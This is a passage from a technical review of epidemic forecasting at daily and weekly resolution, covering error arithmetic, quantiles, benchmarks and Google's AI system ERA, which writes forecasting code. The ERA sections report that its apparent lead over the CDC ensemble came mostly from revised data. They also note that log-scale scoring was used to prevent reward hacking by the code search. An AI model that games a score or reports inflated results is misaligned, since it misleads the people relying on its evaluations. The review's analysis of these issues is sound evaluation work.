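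The model with the most data ranked first on daily counts but third on weekly totals, and its 90% intervals contained only a third of the weekly outcomes. The weekly outcomes included reports that arrived within about three weeks, while the daily models predicted the count after nearly four, so their weekly sums were likely to be too high. This mismatch put all three daily models at a disadvantage against the weekly model, so it cannot explain why they did better than the weekly model. It also does not obviously explain how the daily models ranked against each other.

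Chance may explain much of this result. The weekly coverage figures are all multiples of a third, which implies that the test included only three weeks. Three weeks around one turning point can show how a weekly time step may fail, but they are too few to rank the models. The weekly model took about one second to run, compared with 21 to 58 seconds for the others.

### Does weekly sampling make an epidemic less predictable?

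White and León compared daily and weekly series without using a forecasting model. Their measure, which they call forecastability, treats a series as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The series has a regular pattern that a model might exploit if a few frequencies account for most of the variation, and is random noise if all frequencies contribute equally.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variation is spread. Write *f*(ω) for the share of the variation at frequency ω, scaled so that the total is 1. Then

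*H* = −∫ *f*(ω) log *f*(ω) dω

forecastability = 1 − *H* / log(2π)

where the integral runs from −π to π. For random noise, *f* is the same at every frequency, *H* equals log(2π) and forecastability is zero. For a single regular wave it is close to 100%. Multiplying every count by ten leaves it unchanged.

White and León applied the measure to US hospital admissions for COVID-19 and influenza in 2022/23 and 2023/24. The daily version of each series had a new seven-day total every day, while the weekly version kept only one of these totals per week. The weekly version had lower forecastability. Forecastability increased significantly with a state's population for both diseases in both seasons with daily values, but only for COVID-19 in 2022/23 with weekly values.

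White and León also found that using rolling totals over more days increased forecastability. This is compatible with the previous result because a longer rolling total averages out noise and still provides a value for every day, whereas weekly sampling discards six of every seven values. They suggest that discarding values can make fast fluctuations look like slow ones (aliasing), which spreads the variation more evenly over the remaining frequencies.

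Part of the drop may also come from the measure, because it counts frequencies per observation. A ten-week epidemic wave covers 70 daily values but only ten weekly ones, so its variation tends to occupy more of the available frequency range in the weekly series. In addition, the next value in the daily series shares six of its seven days with the current value, while the next value in the weekly series covers seven new days. Lower forecastability therefore doesn't imply that next week's total is harder to predict from weekly data alone.

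Within a single resolution, forecasts were somewhat more accurate where forecastability was higher. For COVID-19 in 2022/23, forecastability ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the nation, while the log-scale WIS of the hub's ensemble fell from 26% to 14%. Larger populations usually have both higher forecastability and better forecasts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a series' regularity. Forecastability is also calculated from the whole season, including weeks that had not yet happened when teams made their forecasts.

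White and León could not test whether weekly sampling made forecasts worse, because they did not know which hub models had used daily data and which weekly. They say only that the change to weekly reporting may hide information that could improve forecasts.

### Forecasting at several resolutions

With temporal hierarchical forecasting, a team doesn't have to choose between daily and weekly data. It forecasts the daily counts and the weekly total separately, then adjusts the forecasts so that the days add up to the week. The daily model may react sooner to a change, while the weekly model uses less noisy data.

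The adjustment gives more weight to the forecast with the smaller past errors. Suppose the daily forecasts add up to *D* and the weekly model predicts *W*. If their errors are independent, with variances *V*(*D*) and *V*(*W*), the combined total is

[*V*(*W*) × *D* + *V*(*D*) × *W*] / [*V*(*D*) + *V*(*W*)]

For example, the daily forecasts might add up to 770 admissions, with a standard deviation of 60, while the weekly model predicts 700, with a standard deviation of 30. The combined total is 714. If the seven daily forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the method subtracts eight admissions from each so that they add up to 714.

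In practice the errors are usually correlated, so the full method also has to estimate those correlations. Reconciliation guarantees that the forecasts are consistent but not that they are accurate, so if both models miss a turning point, the combined forecast will miss it too. The method also needs daily counts, so applying it to complete national admissions in the United States requires data from before the 2024 change in reporting.

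### Where the results conflict

The tests disagree most about the cost of weekly data. Their designs differ in all three kinds of resolution.

| Study | Input | Model's time step | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | Daily, smoothed | Day | Error for smoothed days and weeks |
| Nash and colleagues, 2026 | Daily or weekly | Day | Error for weekly totals |
| Steyn and colleagues | Daily or weekly | Day | Reproduction number and fit to each model's own data |
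| Epinowcast | Daily, daily counts sent weekly, or weekly totals | Day or week | Error of nowcasts by day and week |
| White and León | Daily or weekly | No model | Regularity of the series |

Nash and colleagues found almost no loss from using weekly totals, but the weekly model in the German comparison did much worse than the daily ones. The difference in time step may explain this. The US forecasts always came from a daily model, even when the input was weekly, whereas the weakest German model had both weekly data and a weekly step. Epinowcast would have needed a fifth model, with a daily step but only weekly totals as input, to find out which of these caused the problem.

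In simulations by Béchade and colleagues, the VAR model got worse with sparser case and mobility data, which also seems to contradict the US result. But they thinned those data to isolated daily readings, which preserve less information than a weekly total because the total includes the cases from all seven days. The algorithm that Nash and colleagues used also takes account of how infections spread.

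The US forecasts are also compatible with weekly series being less forecastable. Daily data may contain extra information that a particular model cannot use, and a model that averages transmission over ten days would miss much of it. Some of that information may have mattered in the early months of 2020, when true daily data gave slightly better forecasts.

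## AI-generated models and machine-learning benchmarks

Forecast hubs have become a popular test for AI systems that write scientific software. A hub fixes the weekly target, the horizons and the score in advance, so a computer can try thousands of forecasting programs and score each one automatically. The hub's archive also contains forecasts by experienced teams for comparison. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) attributes the hubs' popularity to the easily understood task, the numerical scores and the public leaderboards. The most prominent of these AI systems is Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which appeared to beat CDC's COVID-19 ensemble in a retrospective test and then competed on the hubs in real time.

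### How ERA writes forecasting code

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, introduced ERA as a general system for problems in which a computer can score every solution. Nature published the paper in 2026. ERA's language model does not forecast hospital admissions itself. It writes programs that do, and a search procedure chooses which program to improve next:

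1. The language model receives a description of the task, the data, the scoring rule and an earlier program, and writes a new version of that program.
2. ERA runs the new program and calculates its score, which for COVID-19 is the WIS on six past weeks.
3. ERA adds the program to a tree that records which program it came from.
4. ERA selects a program from anywhere in the tree and returns to step 1.

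If ERA always selected the best program so far, it could get stuck on an approach with no room for improvement. It therefore selects the program with the highest value of

priority = rank score + (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *v*)

The rank score is higher for programs that did better than the others. The tree contains *n* programs. Each program's visit count *v* starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every later program descended from it, and *N* is the sum of all visit counts.

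For example, suppose the tree contains 100 programs with 900 visits in total, and rank scores run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. The second term is 0.15 for a program with no descendants and 0.03 for one with nine. ERA would select the program with no descendants over the other even if it ranked up to 12 places lower.

Researchers can also add ideas to the prompt, such as a summary of a published method.

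Aygün and colleagues compared tree search with asking a language model for 1,000 independent solutions and keeping the best. On an influenza forecasting task, a search of 128 programs using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model reduced the WIS from 92.4 to 72.7. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search reduced the WIS only from 85.0 to 84.6, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. These scores come from the validation data, so they measure how well the search optimizes a score, not how well the resulting programs forecast new weeks.

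### The retrospective result for 2024/25

For the COVID-19 test, Aygün and colleagues moved through the 2024/25 season in steps. At each step, ERA searched through 2,000 programs, chose one by its performance over the previous six weeks, and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. The programs used only past weekly admissions and the population of each state or territory. They produced the hub's usual 23 quantiles for the current week and the next three in each of 52 jurisdictions.

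ERA's forecasts had a mean WIS of 25.9, an 11% improvement on the CDC ensemble's 29.1. Their average WIS was also lower in most of the jurisdictions. Each program forecast weeks that had played no part in its selection, so choosing the luckiest of 2,000 programs does not fully explain the result.

In a separate experiment, ERA rebuilt eight of the hub's models from their short public descriptions. One of these models, UMass-ar6_pooled, takes the fourth root of each weekly count and predicts from the last six values, with the same coefficients for every state. Six of the eight replicas scored better than the original submissions. ERA then combined pairs of models, for example UMass-ar6_pooled and a model based on the reproduction number.

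Aygün and colleagues report that 14 of the resulting programs beat the CDC ensemble. Ten were combinations, one was a replica, and three came from ideas that other Google AI tools had proposed. However, the comparison covered only three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. Because there were dozens of candidates and errors tend to coincide across states, some programs could have beaten the ensemble by chance. The season-long result is less vulnerable to chance, but it had another problem.

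### How revised data produced the advantage

For the whole season, ERA used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the hub's teams used the preliminary counts available on each forecast date. ERA's programs therefore often started from a more accurate latest count than the teams had. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods that they ignored this difference. In September 2025, a forecaster at the University of Virginia had already urged caution in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), partly because health agencies often correct their reports later.

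Bracher and Funk obtained ERA's forecasts and divided 1,430 combinations of place and week into five groups by how much the last available count later changed. The table gives ERA's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's.

| Later change in the last available count | Share of cases | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Over 1%, up to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| Over 5%, up to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
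| Over 10%, up to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA's WIS was 31% lower than the ensemble's where the last count was revised by more than a quarter, but ERA had no advantage where the count barely changed. The nine cases with the largest absolute revisions, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for 20% of the overall difference in WIS. ERA's mean WIS in those cases was 88, compared with 189 for the ensemble.

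The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 also accounted for a large part of the difference (28%), though the two sets of forecasts may overlap. ERA's mean WIS for that date was 49, compared with 73 for the ensemble. Bracher and Funk note that data from the holiday season are especially prone to revision.

Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain virtually all of ERA's advantage. However, ERA was still 8% better in cases where the last count changed by 1% to 5%. They sorted the cases only by the last count, and revisions to earlier weeks could also have helped ERA. Running ERA again on archived data would be a more direct test. Still, it is hard to see why a model that was 11% better overall would have no advantage in the fifth of cases with the most reliable data. Sorting the cases by absolute changes gave almost the same result, with a relative WIS of 1.01 where the last count changed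 by at most one admission.

The corrected data also affected which programs ERA selected. During the search, the latest count was always close to final, so a program gained nothing by allowing for late reports. A program chosen this way might rely too heavily on the latest count in real use. The corrected data also affect the comparison between the eight replicas and the original hub models, because the original teams had to use preliminary data.

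Bracher and Funk nonetheless consider it impressive that ERA matched the CDC ensemble. The hubs' ensembles usually beat most individual models, and ERA used only one program at a time.

### The real-time test in 2025/26

Google next submitted forecasts in real time. According to Google Research (2026), it entered FluSight when the season's challenge opened in November 2025 and joined CDC's COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. It submitted influenza forecasts every week for every state and horizon.

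Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that their LLM-guided system consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hub ensembles. The system generated a varied set of models for each disease and combined them into an ensemble. This worked even for RSV, which had little past data because US hospitals had been required to report RSV admissions only since November 2024.

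Martinson and colleagues also ran retrospective experiments to test which parts of the method mattered. Optimizing a score on the log scale prevented reward hacking, in which a search improves the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. This is probably because a few large states dominate the ordinary WIS, so a program can score well by fitting those states and neglecting the rest. The system also used an automated judge to check that the code followed the scientific theory it was meant to implement.

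In April 2026, Google Research reported that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Both rankings used the WIS on the log scale. There was no public leaderboard for RSV, so Google relied on its own analysis, which showed similarly strong results. Bracher and Funk say the model topped the leaderboard for all three diseases, but for RSV this can only refer to Google's own analysis.

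The Google project had close ties to the hubs. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who helped lead the original US COVID-19 hub, runs the two public leaderboards. He is also a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. Others therefore have good reason to check the results, but little reason to doubt them, because Google submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known and FluSight stores all submissions in a public repository, where anyone can use them to recalculate the influenza scores.

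Google's influenza forecasts were also part of the ensemble they were compared with. A chart from CDC (2026) for 30 May includes Google's model among the forecasts for Alabama, and CDC says its state charts show only models in the FluSight ensemble. The ensemble is a median of several dozen forecasts, so Google's model probably had little effect on it.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Bracher and Funk's reanalysis shows that the 2024/25 test did not demonstrate an advantage for ERA over the CDC ensemble, but it leaves open whether ERA could achieve one. ERA matched the ensemble in the cases with nearly final data, so a modest improvement would have been enough to overtake it.

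Google had also changed the method. In the retrospective test, ERA relied on whichever program had done best over the last six weeks, and such a program's rank is usually partly due to luck. The 2025/26 system combined many programs, so their individual errors could partly cancel out. Bracher and Funk give this change as one reason the findings do not conflict. The other is that relative performance can vary considerably over time, as it did for many of the influenza models FluSight evaluated.

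So far, the real-time evidence for influenza covers one season. Google's model was not among the 46 forecasts that CDC listed for 11 November 2026, and CDC gave no reason. The result also applies only to weekly totals, because none of the three hubs asked for daily admissions.

Bracher and Funk recommend testing new methods in real time where possible, and on archived real-time data otherwise. Software is beginning to appear that retrieves and preserves old versions of the data for such tests.

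### SpatialEpiBench: the same settings for days and weeks

Waiting a season for results is slow, so machine-learning researchers mostly use benchmarks, collections of past data with fixed rules for testing models. The US hubs now score only weekly admissions, but many benchmarks mix daily and weekly data, and the same rule can set quite different tasks for each.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested in *SPATIALEPIBENCH* whether models forecast better when given information about which regions border each other. Their benchmark has nine daily datasets and two weekly ones, mostly on COVID-19 in the United States. They measure the model's input and training data by the number of observations, whether each observation covers a day or a week.

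| Setting | Daily datasets | Weekly datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Input for each forecast, 12 observations | 12 days | 12 weeks |
| Training history, 100 observations | 100 days | About 23 months |
| Time between retraining, 8 steps | 8 days | 8 weeks |
| Furthest horizon | 28 days | 4 weeks |

The furthest horizon is four weeks for both the daily and weekly datasets, but the daily models predict that far ahead from only 12 days of input. That is barely enough to show a weekly reporting cycle, because two days of the week appear only once. The daily training history of 100 days is too short to show a yearly seasonal pattern, whereas the weekly history covers nearly two years. A difference in performance between the daily and weekly datasets could come from any of these settings, from the diseases or from the types of data.

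Lyu and colleagues tested 11 models that use information about neighbouring regions and two that treat each region separately. Most did worse than a baseline that repeated the last observed value. Every model was more accurate than the baseline in fewer than half of its forecasts.

This measure favours the baseline when counts are low. If a region reports no cases on the last observed day and none on the target day, the baseline is exactly right and no model can beat it. Zeros are usually more common in daily data than in weekly totals. But low counts cannot explain the whole result, because most models also had larger errors than the baseline on average.

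Results differ between the two datasets that Lyu and colleagues examined by horizon. On weekly influenza-like illness, every model did worse than the baseline one week ahead, but some slightly outperformed it at four weeks. On daily doctor visits for COVID-like illness, the results were much noisier, particularly at 7, 14 and 28 days. Lyu and colleagues suspect weekday effects. At these horizons, the last observed day and the target day fall on the same weekday, so the baseline reproduces a regular weekly cycle without modelling it.

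The models did no better during outbreaks, when the baseline of repeating the last value should work poorly. Almost all had higher errors than the baseline, by up to 12%, and all predicted too little growth. In one test case, a month-long rise in COVID-19 cases in Missouri around New Year, some models predicted only small increases, and others detected the outbreak only near its end.

Lyu and colleagues then tried several additions to the models, including a correction for the day of the week or the time of year, and equations for how infections spread. Some additions reduced a model's error by more than 20%, but adding one without testing it first more often made the model worse. Even with the best combination for each model and dataset, which a forecaster could not have known beforehand, many models did worse than the baseline.

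Lyu and colleagues also used an AI system, TusoAI, to develop a new model. Like ERA, TusoAI repeatedly rewrites code to improve a score. After 24 hours on the weekly influenza data, it produced a model that beat the baseline on 6 of the 11 datasets. The system had tried more than 250 ways of representing the links between neighbouring regions, but the model kept much of its advantage when the researchers removed all of them.

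These results are less encouraging than those of the hubs, where most contributed models beat the baseline in some seasons. But the tasks differ. Hub teams can use other data sources and adjust their models to one disease, and their scores also depend on how well they express uncertainty. SpatialEpiBench scores only point forecasts (single predicted values). Many of its models were developed for other purposes, especially traffic forecasting, and had only 100 observations to learn from at a time.

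### EpiCastBench and IDOBE

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps each dataset's original temporal resolution, while *IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) converts all its data to weekly resolution.

| | SpatialEpiBench | EpiCastBench | IDOBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9 daily and 2 weekly datasets | 19 daily, 16 weekly and 5 monthly datasets | 10,799 outbreaks, all weekly |
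| Horizons | 1 to 28 days, or 1 to 4 weeks | 7 to 30 days, 4 to 12 weeks, or 6 to 24 months | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Input for each forecast | 12 observations | 24 observations | All weeks observed so far |
| Forecasts scored | Single values | Single values | Single values and 23 quantiles |

In EpiCastBench, a "short-term" forecast covers seven days, four weeks or six months, depending on the dataset. If one COVID-19 infection leads to the next after five days on average, seven days cover 1.4 rounds of transmission and four weeks cover 5.6. A model's average short-term score therefore combines tasks of very different difficulty.

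EpiCastBench also cannot separate the effect of resolution from that of the disease, because all 19 of its daily datasets are about COVID-19. It includes both daily and weekly COVID-19 data for Canada, but the daily series ends in December 2020 and the weekly one runs until May 2024, so a difference in scores could reflect the later waves.

Unlike most hub organisers, Adiga and colleagues explain why they chose weekly data. They cite reporting noise and day-of-week effects in daily counts, and add that many forecasting projects ask for weekly forecasts. They summed the daily COVID-19 case counts from Sunday to Saturday, as the US hubs did. This affected only 981 of the outbreaks in the benchmark (9%), because no other data were available by day. About three-quarters of the outbreaks come from historical weekly records of diseases such as polio, measles and smallpox.

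IDOBE also follows the hubs most closely in its scoring. It requires the same 23 quantiles and uses a normalized version of the WIS alongside scores for single values. In its tests of 11 models, simple feed-forward neural networks performed most consistently, but traditional statistical methods did slightly better before an outbreak's peak. Health agencies may care most about that period, so the most consistent model overall may not be the most useful to them.

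IDOBE selects its test cases using information that forecasters would not have had at the time. An algorithm smooths each series, cuts it at the low points between waves, and keeps only segments that last from 8 to 52 weeks. Each segment includes four extra weeks on either side. The test therefore consists mostly of periods in which a substantial wave occurred, so a model that often predicts waves has fewer chances to raise a false alarm than in continuous use. Cramer and colleagues gave a similar warning about evaluating forecasts only at turning points.

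The three benchmarks also provide little evidence about how models cope with data revisions. Lyu and colleagues use only observations from before each forecast date, but they use the final versions of those observations, a limitation they acknowledge. EpiCastBench and IDOBE are collections of historical series with one value for each place and period, so they don't show how counts changed as reports arrived.

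Using corrected data is a smaller problem for comparisons within a benchmark than it was for ERA's retrospective test, because all the models get the same data. The errors are still likely to be smaller than they would be in real time, and the rankings could also change. A model that depends heavily on the latest count would probably lose the most accuracy in real time, as would a baseline that repeats that count.

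### Foundation models

Foundation models for time series learn from large datasets from many fields and can then forecast a new series with little or no further training. They could be useful early in an epidemic, when there are few past observations. EpiCastBench includes two of them, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, among its 15 models. Chronos-2 did well in the comparison with RespiCast's ensemble, particularly at longer horizons.

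Retrospective tests can again give these models an unfair advantage by using revised data. Bracher and Funk cite *From naive to foundation*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Li and Perra, as an example of a study that mentions its use of revised data only as a limitation. They think researchers tend to underestimate how much revised data can distort the results.

Foundation models may also have been trained on the test data. Aygün and colleagues report that this was a widespread problem in GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, which changed its definition of an untrained or "zero-shot" forecast as a result. The same could happen with epidemic data, since the main COVID-19 and influenza series have been public for years. Testing on archived versions of the counts would not prevent this, because a model could have learned the later course of the epidemic from another copy.

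## Comparing forecast skill across daily and weekly resolution

The main evaluations of real forecasts differ in target, horizon and baseline as well as in resolution. The table lists ten of them.

| Evaluation | Target | Resolution and horizons | Baseline | Score | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reich and colleagues, 2019 | US doctor visits for influenza-like illness | Weekly, 1–4 weeks | Historical average | Modified log score | In most seasons 15 of 22 models beat the baseline at 1 week, 7 at 4 weeks |
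| Mathis and colleagues | US influenza admissions | Weekly, 1–4 weeks | Last weekly count | WIS | Ensemble 18% better than baseline, then 23% |
| Cramer and colleagues | US COVID-19 deaths | Weekly, 1–4 weeks | Last weekly count | WIS | Ensemble 39% better |
| Lopez and colleagues | US COVID-19 cases | Weekly, 1–4 weeks | Last weekly count | WIS | 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states |
| Reich and colleagues, 2021 | US COVID-19 admissions | Daily, 1–28 days | Last daily count | WIS, summed by week | Ensemble's lead shrank with the horizon |
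| Bracher and colleagues, 2021 and 2022 | Cases and deaths, Germany and Poland | Weekly, mainly 1–2 weeks | Last weekly count | WIS | Lead shrank in week 2 for cases but not for deaths |
| Sherratt and colleagues, 2023 | Cases and deaths, 32 European countries | Weekly, 1–4 weeks | Last weekly count | WIS | Lead fell from 38% to 10% for cases, from 31% to 24% for deaths |
| Meakin and colleagues | COVID-19 admissions, English hospital trusts | Daily, days 7 and 14 | Last daily count | WIS | Ensemble 29% better at 7 days, 24% at 14 |
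| Béchade and colleagues | Patients in hospital, simulated outbreaks | Daily, days 7 and 14 | Moving average | Rank by WIS | Transmission models ranked better at 14 days than at 7 |
| Aygün and colleagues | US COVID-19 admissions | Weekly, current week and next 3 | CDC ensemble | WIS | ERA 11% better, mostly because it used revised data |

Nine of the ten evaluations use the WIS in some form, and the ensembles of the hubs and of the English trust study all beat a simple baseline on average. The table does not show that weekly forecasts are more skilful than daily ones, because all three daily evaluations concern hospital numbers and none of the weekly evaluations of cases or deaths has a daily counterpart. The US ensemble for weekly deaths beat its baseline by 39% and the English ensemble for daily admissions beat its baseline by 24 to 29%, but these results also come from different countries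 and use different baselines.

The raw scores are even harder to compare because, as *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) points out, the WIS grows with the size of the target. In a state that admits 100 people a day, a 10% error is 10 admissions in the daily count but 70 in the weekly total. Dividing the weekly score by seven corrects for this only if the forecast is wrong by the same amount every day.

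### How daily errors add up

*A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) notes that forecasters usually prefer weekly steps because they average out the noise in daily counts. How much noise this removes depends on whether the errors on different days are correlated.

Suppose that the error for each day has standard deviation σ, and that the errors for any two days have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A week has 7 variances of σ² and 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs of different days, each with covariance ρσ²:

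variance of the weekly error = 7σ² + 42ρσ² = 7σ²(1 + 6ρ)

If the daily mean is μ, the weekly mean is 7μ, so the standard deviation of the weekly error relative to the mean is

relative weekly error = (σ/μ) × √((1 + 6ρ)/7)

The table applies this to a state with a daily mean of 100 and σ = 20. The last two columns use an approximation from Bosse and colleagues for a forecaster who knows the true distribution. If that distribution is roughly normal, the forecaster's expected CRPS, which the WIS approximates, is the standard deviation divided by √π. On the log scale, it is the relative error divided by √π.

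| Target | Standard deviation | Relative error | Expected score | Expected score, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 | 20% | 11 | 0.113 |
| One week, ρ = 0 | 53 | 7.6% | 30 | 0.043 |
| One week, ρ = 0.5 | 106 | 15.1% | 60 | 0.085 |
| One week, ρ = 1 | 140 | 20% | 79 | 0.113 |

The absolute error grows in all three weekly cases, while the relative error falls by more than half in one, by a quarter in another and not at all in the third. The forecaster is equally good in every row, so a reader could not tell who forecasts better from a published score of 11 for daily forecasts and 60 for weekly ones.

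Daily errors can also offset each other. If a hospital records some of Sunday's admissions on Monday, a forecast that doesn't account for this is too high on Sunday and too low on Monday, and the two errors cancel in the weekly total. If the errors for every pair of days have the same correlation, it can be no lower than −1/6, and at that value the weekly error is zero.

Scoring on the log scale removes the factor of seven between weekly and daily counts, but not the difference in noise. The log scale is better suited to comparing large and small places. For cases two weeks ahead in Europe, Bosse and colleagues estimated that a tenfold larger median forecast went with a WIS about 7.5 times as high, so relative errors were fairly similar across places. Summing daily counts into weekly totals, by contrast, changes the relative error.

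When counts are small, the usual step of adding 1 before taking logarithms affects daily counts more than weekly totals. If a state goes from 2 admissions a day to 4, the logarithm rises by 0.51 after adding 1. The weekly total goes from 14 to 28, and its logarithm rises by 0.66 after the same step, much closer to the 0.69 that a doubling gives when nothing is added. An evaluator who wants the same treatment at both resolutions could add 7 to the weekly totals, which gives 0.51 again.

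### Why weekly scores can fall off faster

Real forecast errors combine random variation that differs from day to day with error from a wrong level or growth rate, which affects the whole week. If each part has a standard deviation of 14.1 admissions, the total standard deviation is 20 and ρ is 0.5, as in the third row of the table.

The shared part usually grows with the horizon, while the daily noise stays about the same. If the shared part reaches 40 by the fourth week, the correlation is 0.89, and summing over the week hardly helps.

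| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error for a single day | 20% | 42% | 2.1 times |
| Relative error for the weekly total | 15% | 40% | 2.7 times |

The same forecasts seem to deteriorate faster when scored by week than by day. Daily noise raises the error at every horizon, but it makes the most difference at short horizons, where the rest of the error is small. When two hubs are compared, the daily one should therefore show a flatter error curve, even if the models are equally good.

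### A test on norovirus cases in England

In *An application of nowcasting methods*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored the same models at daily and weekly resolution. The models estimated laboratory-confirmed norovirus cases in England in the winter of 2023/24. About 20% of a typical week's cases reached the national database only in the following week, so every Sunday the models estimated the final counts for the seven days just ended. These estimates are nowcasts, but the arithmetic is the same as for forecasts.

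All the models produced daily forecasts. To get weekly estimates, Mellor and colleagues added up the seven days in each simulation, then took the median and intervals of the totals. The baseline repeated the count from the same weekday a week earlier.

The table lists the mean absolute errors and the value of ρ at which the formula above would produce the observed ratio of weekly to daily error. The formula gives a ratio of 2.6 if daily errors are independent and 7 if they are perfectly correlated.

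| Model | Daily error | Weekly error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-weekday baseline | 7.73 | 29.74 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Time-series model | 7.18 | 34.04 | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| Time-series model with online symptom data | 15.36 | 100.35 | 6.5 | 0.85 |
| Epinowcast | 4.07 | 22.35 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Generalised additive model | 3.39 | 16.00 | 4.7 | 0.36 |

The implied correlations are rough because they depend on errors being about equally large every day, whereas late reports make Sunday much harder to estimate than Monday. The calculation also counts a constant bias as correlation. But the ratios differ a lot between models, so no single factor would convert daily errors into weekly ones.

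The same time-series model, tested on the same data, had 7% lower error than the baseline by day but 14% higher error by week. This is probably because the baseline's daily errors were mostly noise from individual days, which largely cancelled out over a week, while the time-series model tended to be too high or too low for several days in a row.

The time-series model's WIS was 41% better than the baseline's at daily resolution and 29% better at weekly resolution. This comparison favours the model because Mellor and colleagues gave the baseline no prediction intervals. The baseline's WIS was therefore just its absolute error, while the other models could also improve their scores by expressing uncertainty. All the other models, including an ensemble of three of them, also had a worse relative WIS by week than by day. The generalised additive model, which fits smooth curves to the cases and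 the reporting delays, was the best at both resolutions.

Nowcasts of the 2022 mpox outbreak in New York City also gave mixed results. In *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*, weekly estimates of cases by date of symptom onset did worse than daily ones on the study's average score but typically had a smaller relative error. For cases by date of diagnosis, weekly estimates typically had a larger relative error. Under the formula, relative error should be smaller for a week even without any gain in skill, so the smaller error for onset dates isn't strong evidence for the weekly version.

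### Why daily quantiles cannot be added

Mellor and colleagues could score their models by week only because they had kept the simulations. Most hubs collect quantiles instead, and summing the quantiles for seven days does not give the quantiles for the week.

In the example with σ = 20, a 95% interval for one day extends 1.96 × 20 ≈ 39 admissions on either side of the median. Adding the bounds of seven such intervals gives ±274 for the week, which is correct if ρ = 1, meaning that the error is the same every day. The correct interval is ±207 if ρ = 0.5 and ±104 if the errors are independent. In the independent case, the summed interval is more than two and a half times too wide and would contain nearly every outcome, so the team would look very underconfident even though its daily forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

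Daily quantiles, even medians, do not always add up to the weekly quantile. If a small county averages one admission every two days, with Poisson noise, the median for each day is 0, so the seven medians add up to 0, but the median for the weekly total is 3. The seven daily 95% quantiles add up to 14, while the 95% quantile for the weekly total is 7.

Daily quantiles don't show how the days depend on each other. Suppose two models each give a 50% chance of 80 admissions and a 50% chance of 120 on every day of the week. In the first model, every day has the same count, so the weekly total is either 560 or 840. In the second, the days are independent, and the total falls between 640 and 760 seven times out of eight. Both models have the same daily quantiles, so those quantiles alone can't show which distribution of weekly totals a team expected.

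*Harnessing the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Taylor and Taylor, 2021) describes the same problem with forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths. The hub collected both weekly deaths and the running total since the start of the pandemic. Either series can be calculated from the other by addition or subtraction in past data, but with probabilistic forecasts this works only one week ahead, because the total two weeks ahead depends on how errors in the first week relate to errors in the second.

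### What sample trajectories preserve

Each sample trajectory is a single simulated path, so it has a definite weekly total. To convert a daily forecast to weekly resolution, an evaluator adds up each path by week and then takes the quantiles of the totals. A hub building an ensemble should do this for each model before combining the forecasts, because taking the median of the daily quantiles first would discard the paths.

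In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) measured the information that quantiles leave out. They used projections from the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which, unlike plain forecasts, depend on stated assumptions, for example about vaccination. In July 2022, five teams supplied up to 100 trajectories each for every scenario and target in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. The targets were weekly cases and deaths over periods of up to a year.

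Sherratt and colleagues used the 5,920 trajectories to estimate the size and timing of peaks and the total burden. The total exceeded that of the preceding year in 10% of the trajectories. Weekly quantiles could not have provided that figure because they do not include the correlation between weeks. Daily quantiles cannot provide a weekly interval for the same reason.

Sherratt and colleagues also found that the upper tail of the ensemble depended heavily on how they combined the models. For Spanish cases, the upper end of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when they pooled the trajectories, but only 173 when they took the median of the models' quantiles. The median removed high values that only a minority of the models' forecasts included. Collecting quantiles does not make this loss inevitable, since a linear opinion pool, which averages the models' probabilities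 instead of their quantiles, gave nearly the same result as pooling the trajectories.

Quantiles still have practical advantages. The files are smaller, and models that produce quantiles without simulating trajectories can take part. Sherratt and colleagues add that quantiles may be more stable than a small sample of trajectories. With 100 trajectories, the 99% quantile depends on the one or two highest values.

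Summing simulated daily trajectories gives a correct weekly forecast only if the model captures the dependence between days. For norovirus, the 90% intervals of the generalised additive model contained 89% of daily outcomes but only 78% of weekly ones, and coverage of its 50% intervals fell from 57% to 35%. Its simulated days were probably too independent, so daily errors cancelled more in the simulations than in reality. Coverage of Epinowcast's 90% intervals instead rose from 88% to 96%. The weekly percentages are all consistent with a sample of 23 weeks, in which one week changes coverage by about four points, so only the larger shifts mean much.

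### How resolution changes the baseline

Dividing by a baseline's score makes daily and weekly results comparable only if the two baselines are equally hard to beat, and they usually aren't. Suppose a state admits 110 patients each weekday and 75 each weekend day, for 700 every week. The table shows the average daily error of four baselines over the next week.

| What the baseline repeats | Forecast | Average error per day |
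|---|---|---|
| Sunday's count | 75 every day | 25 |
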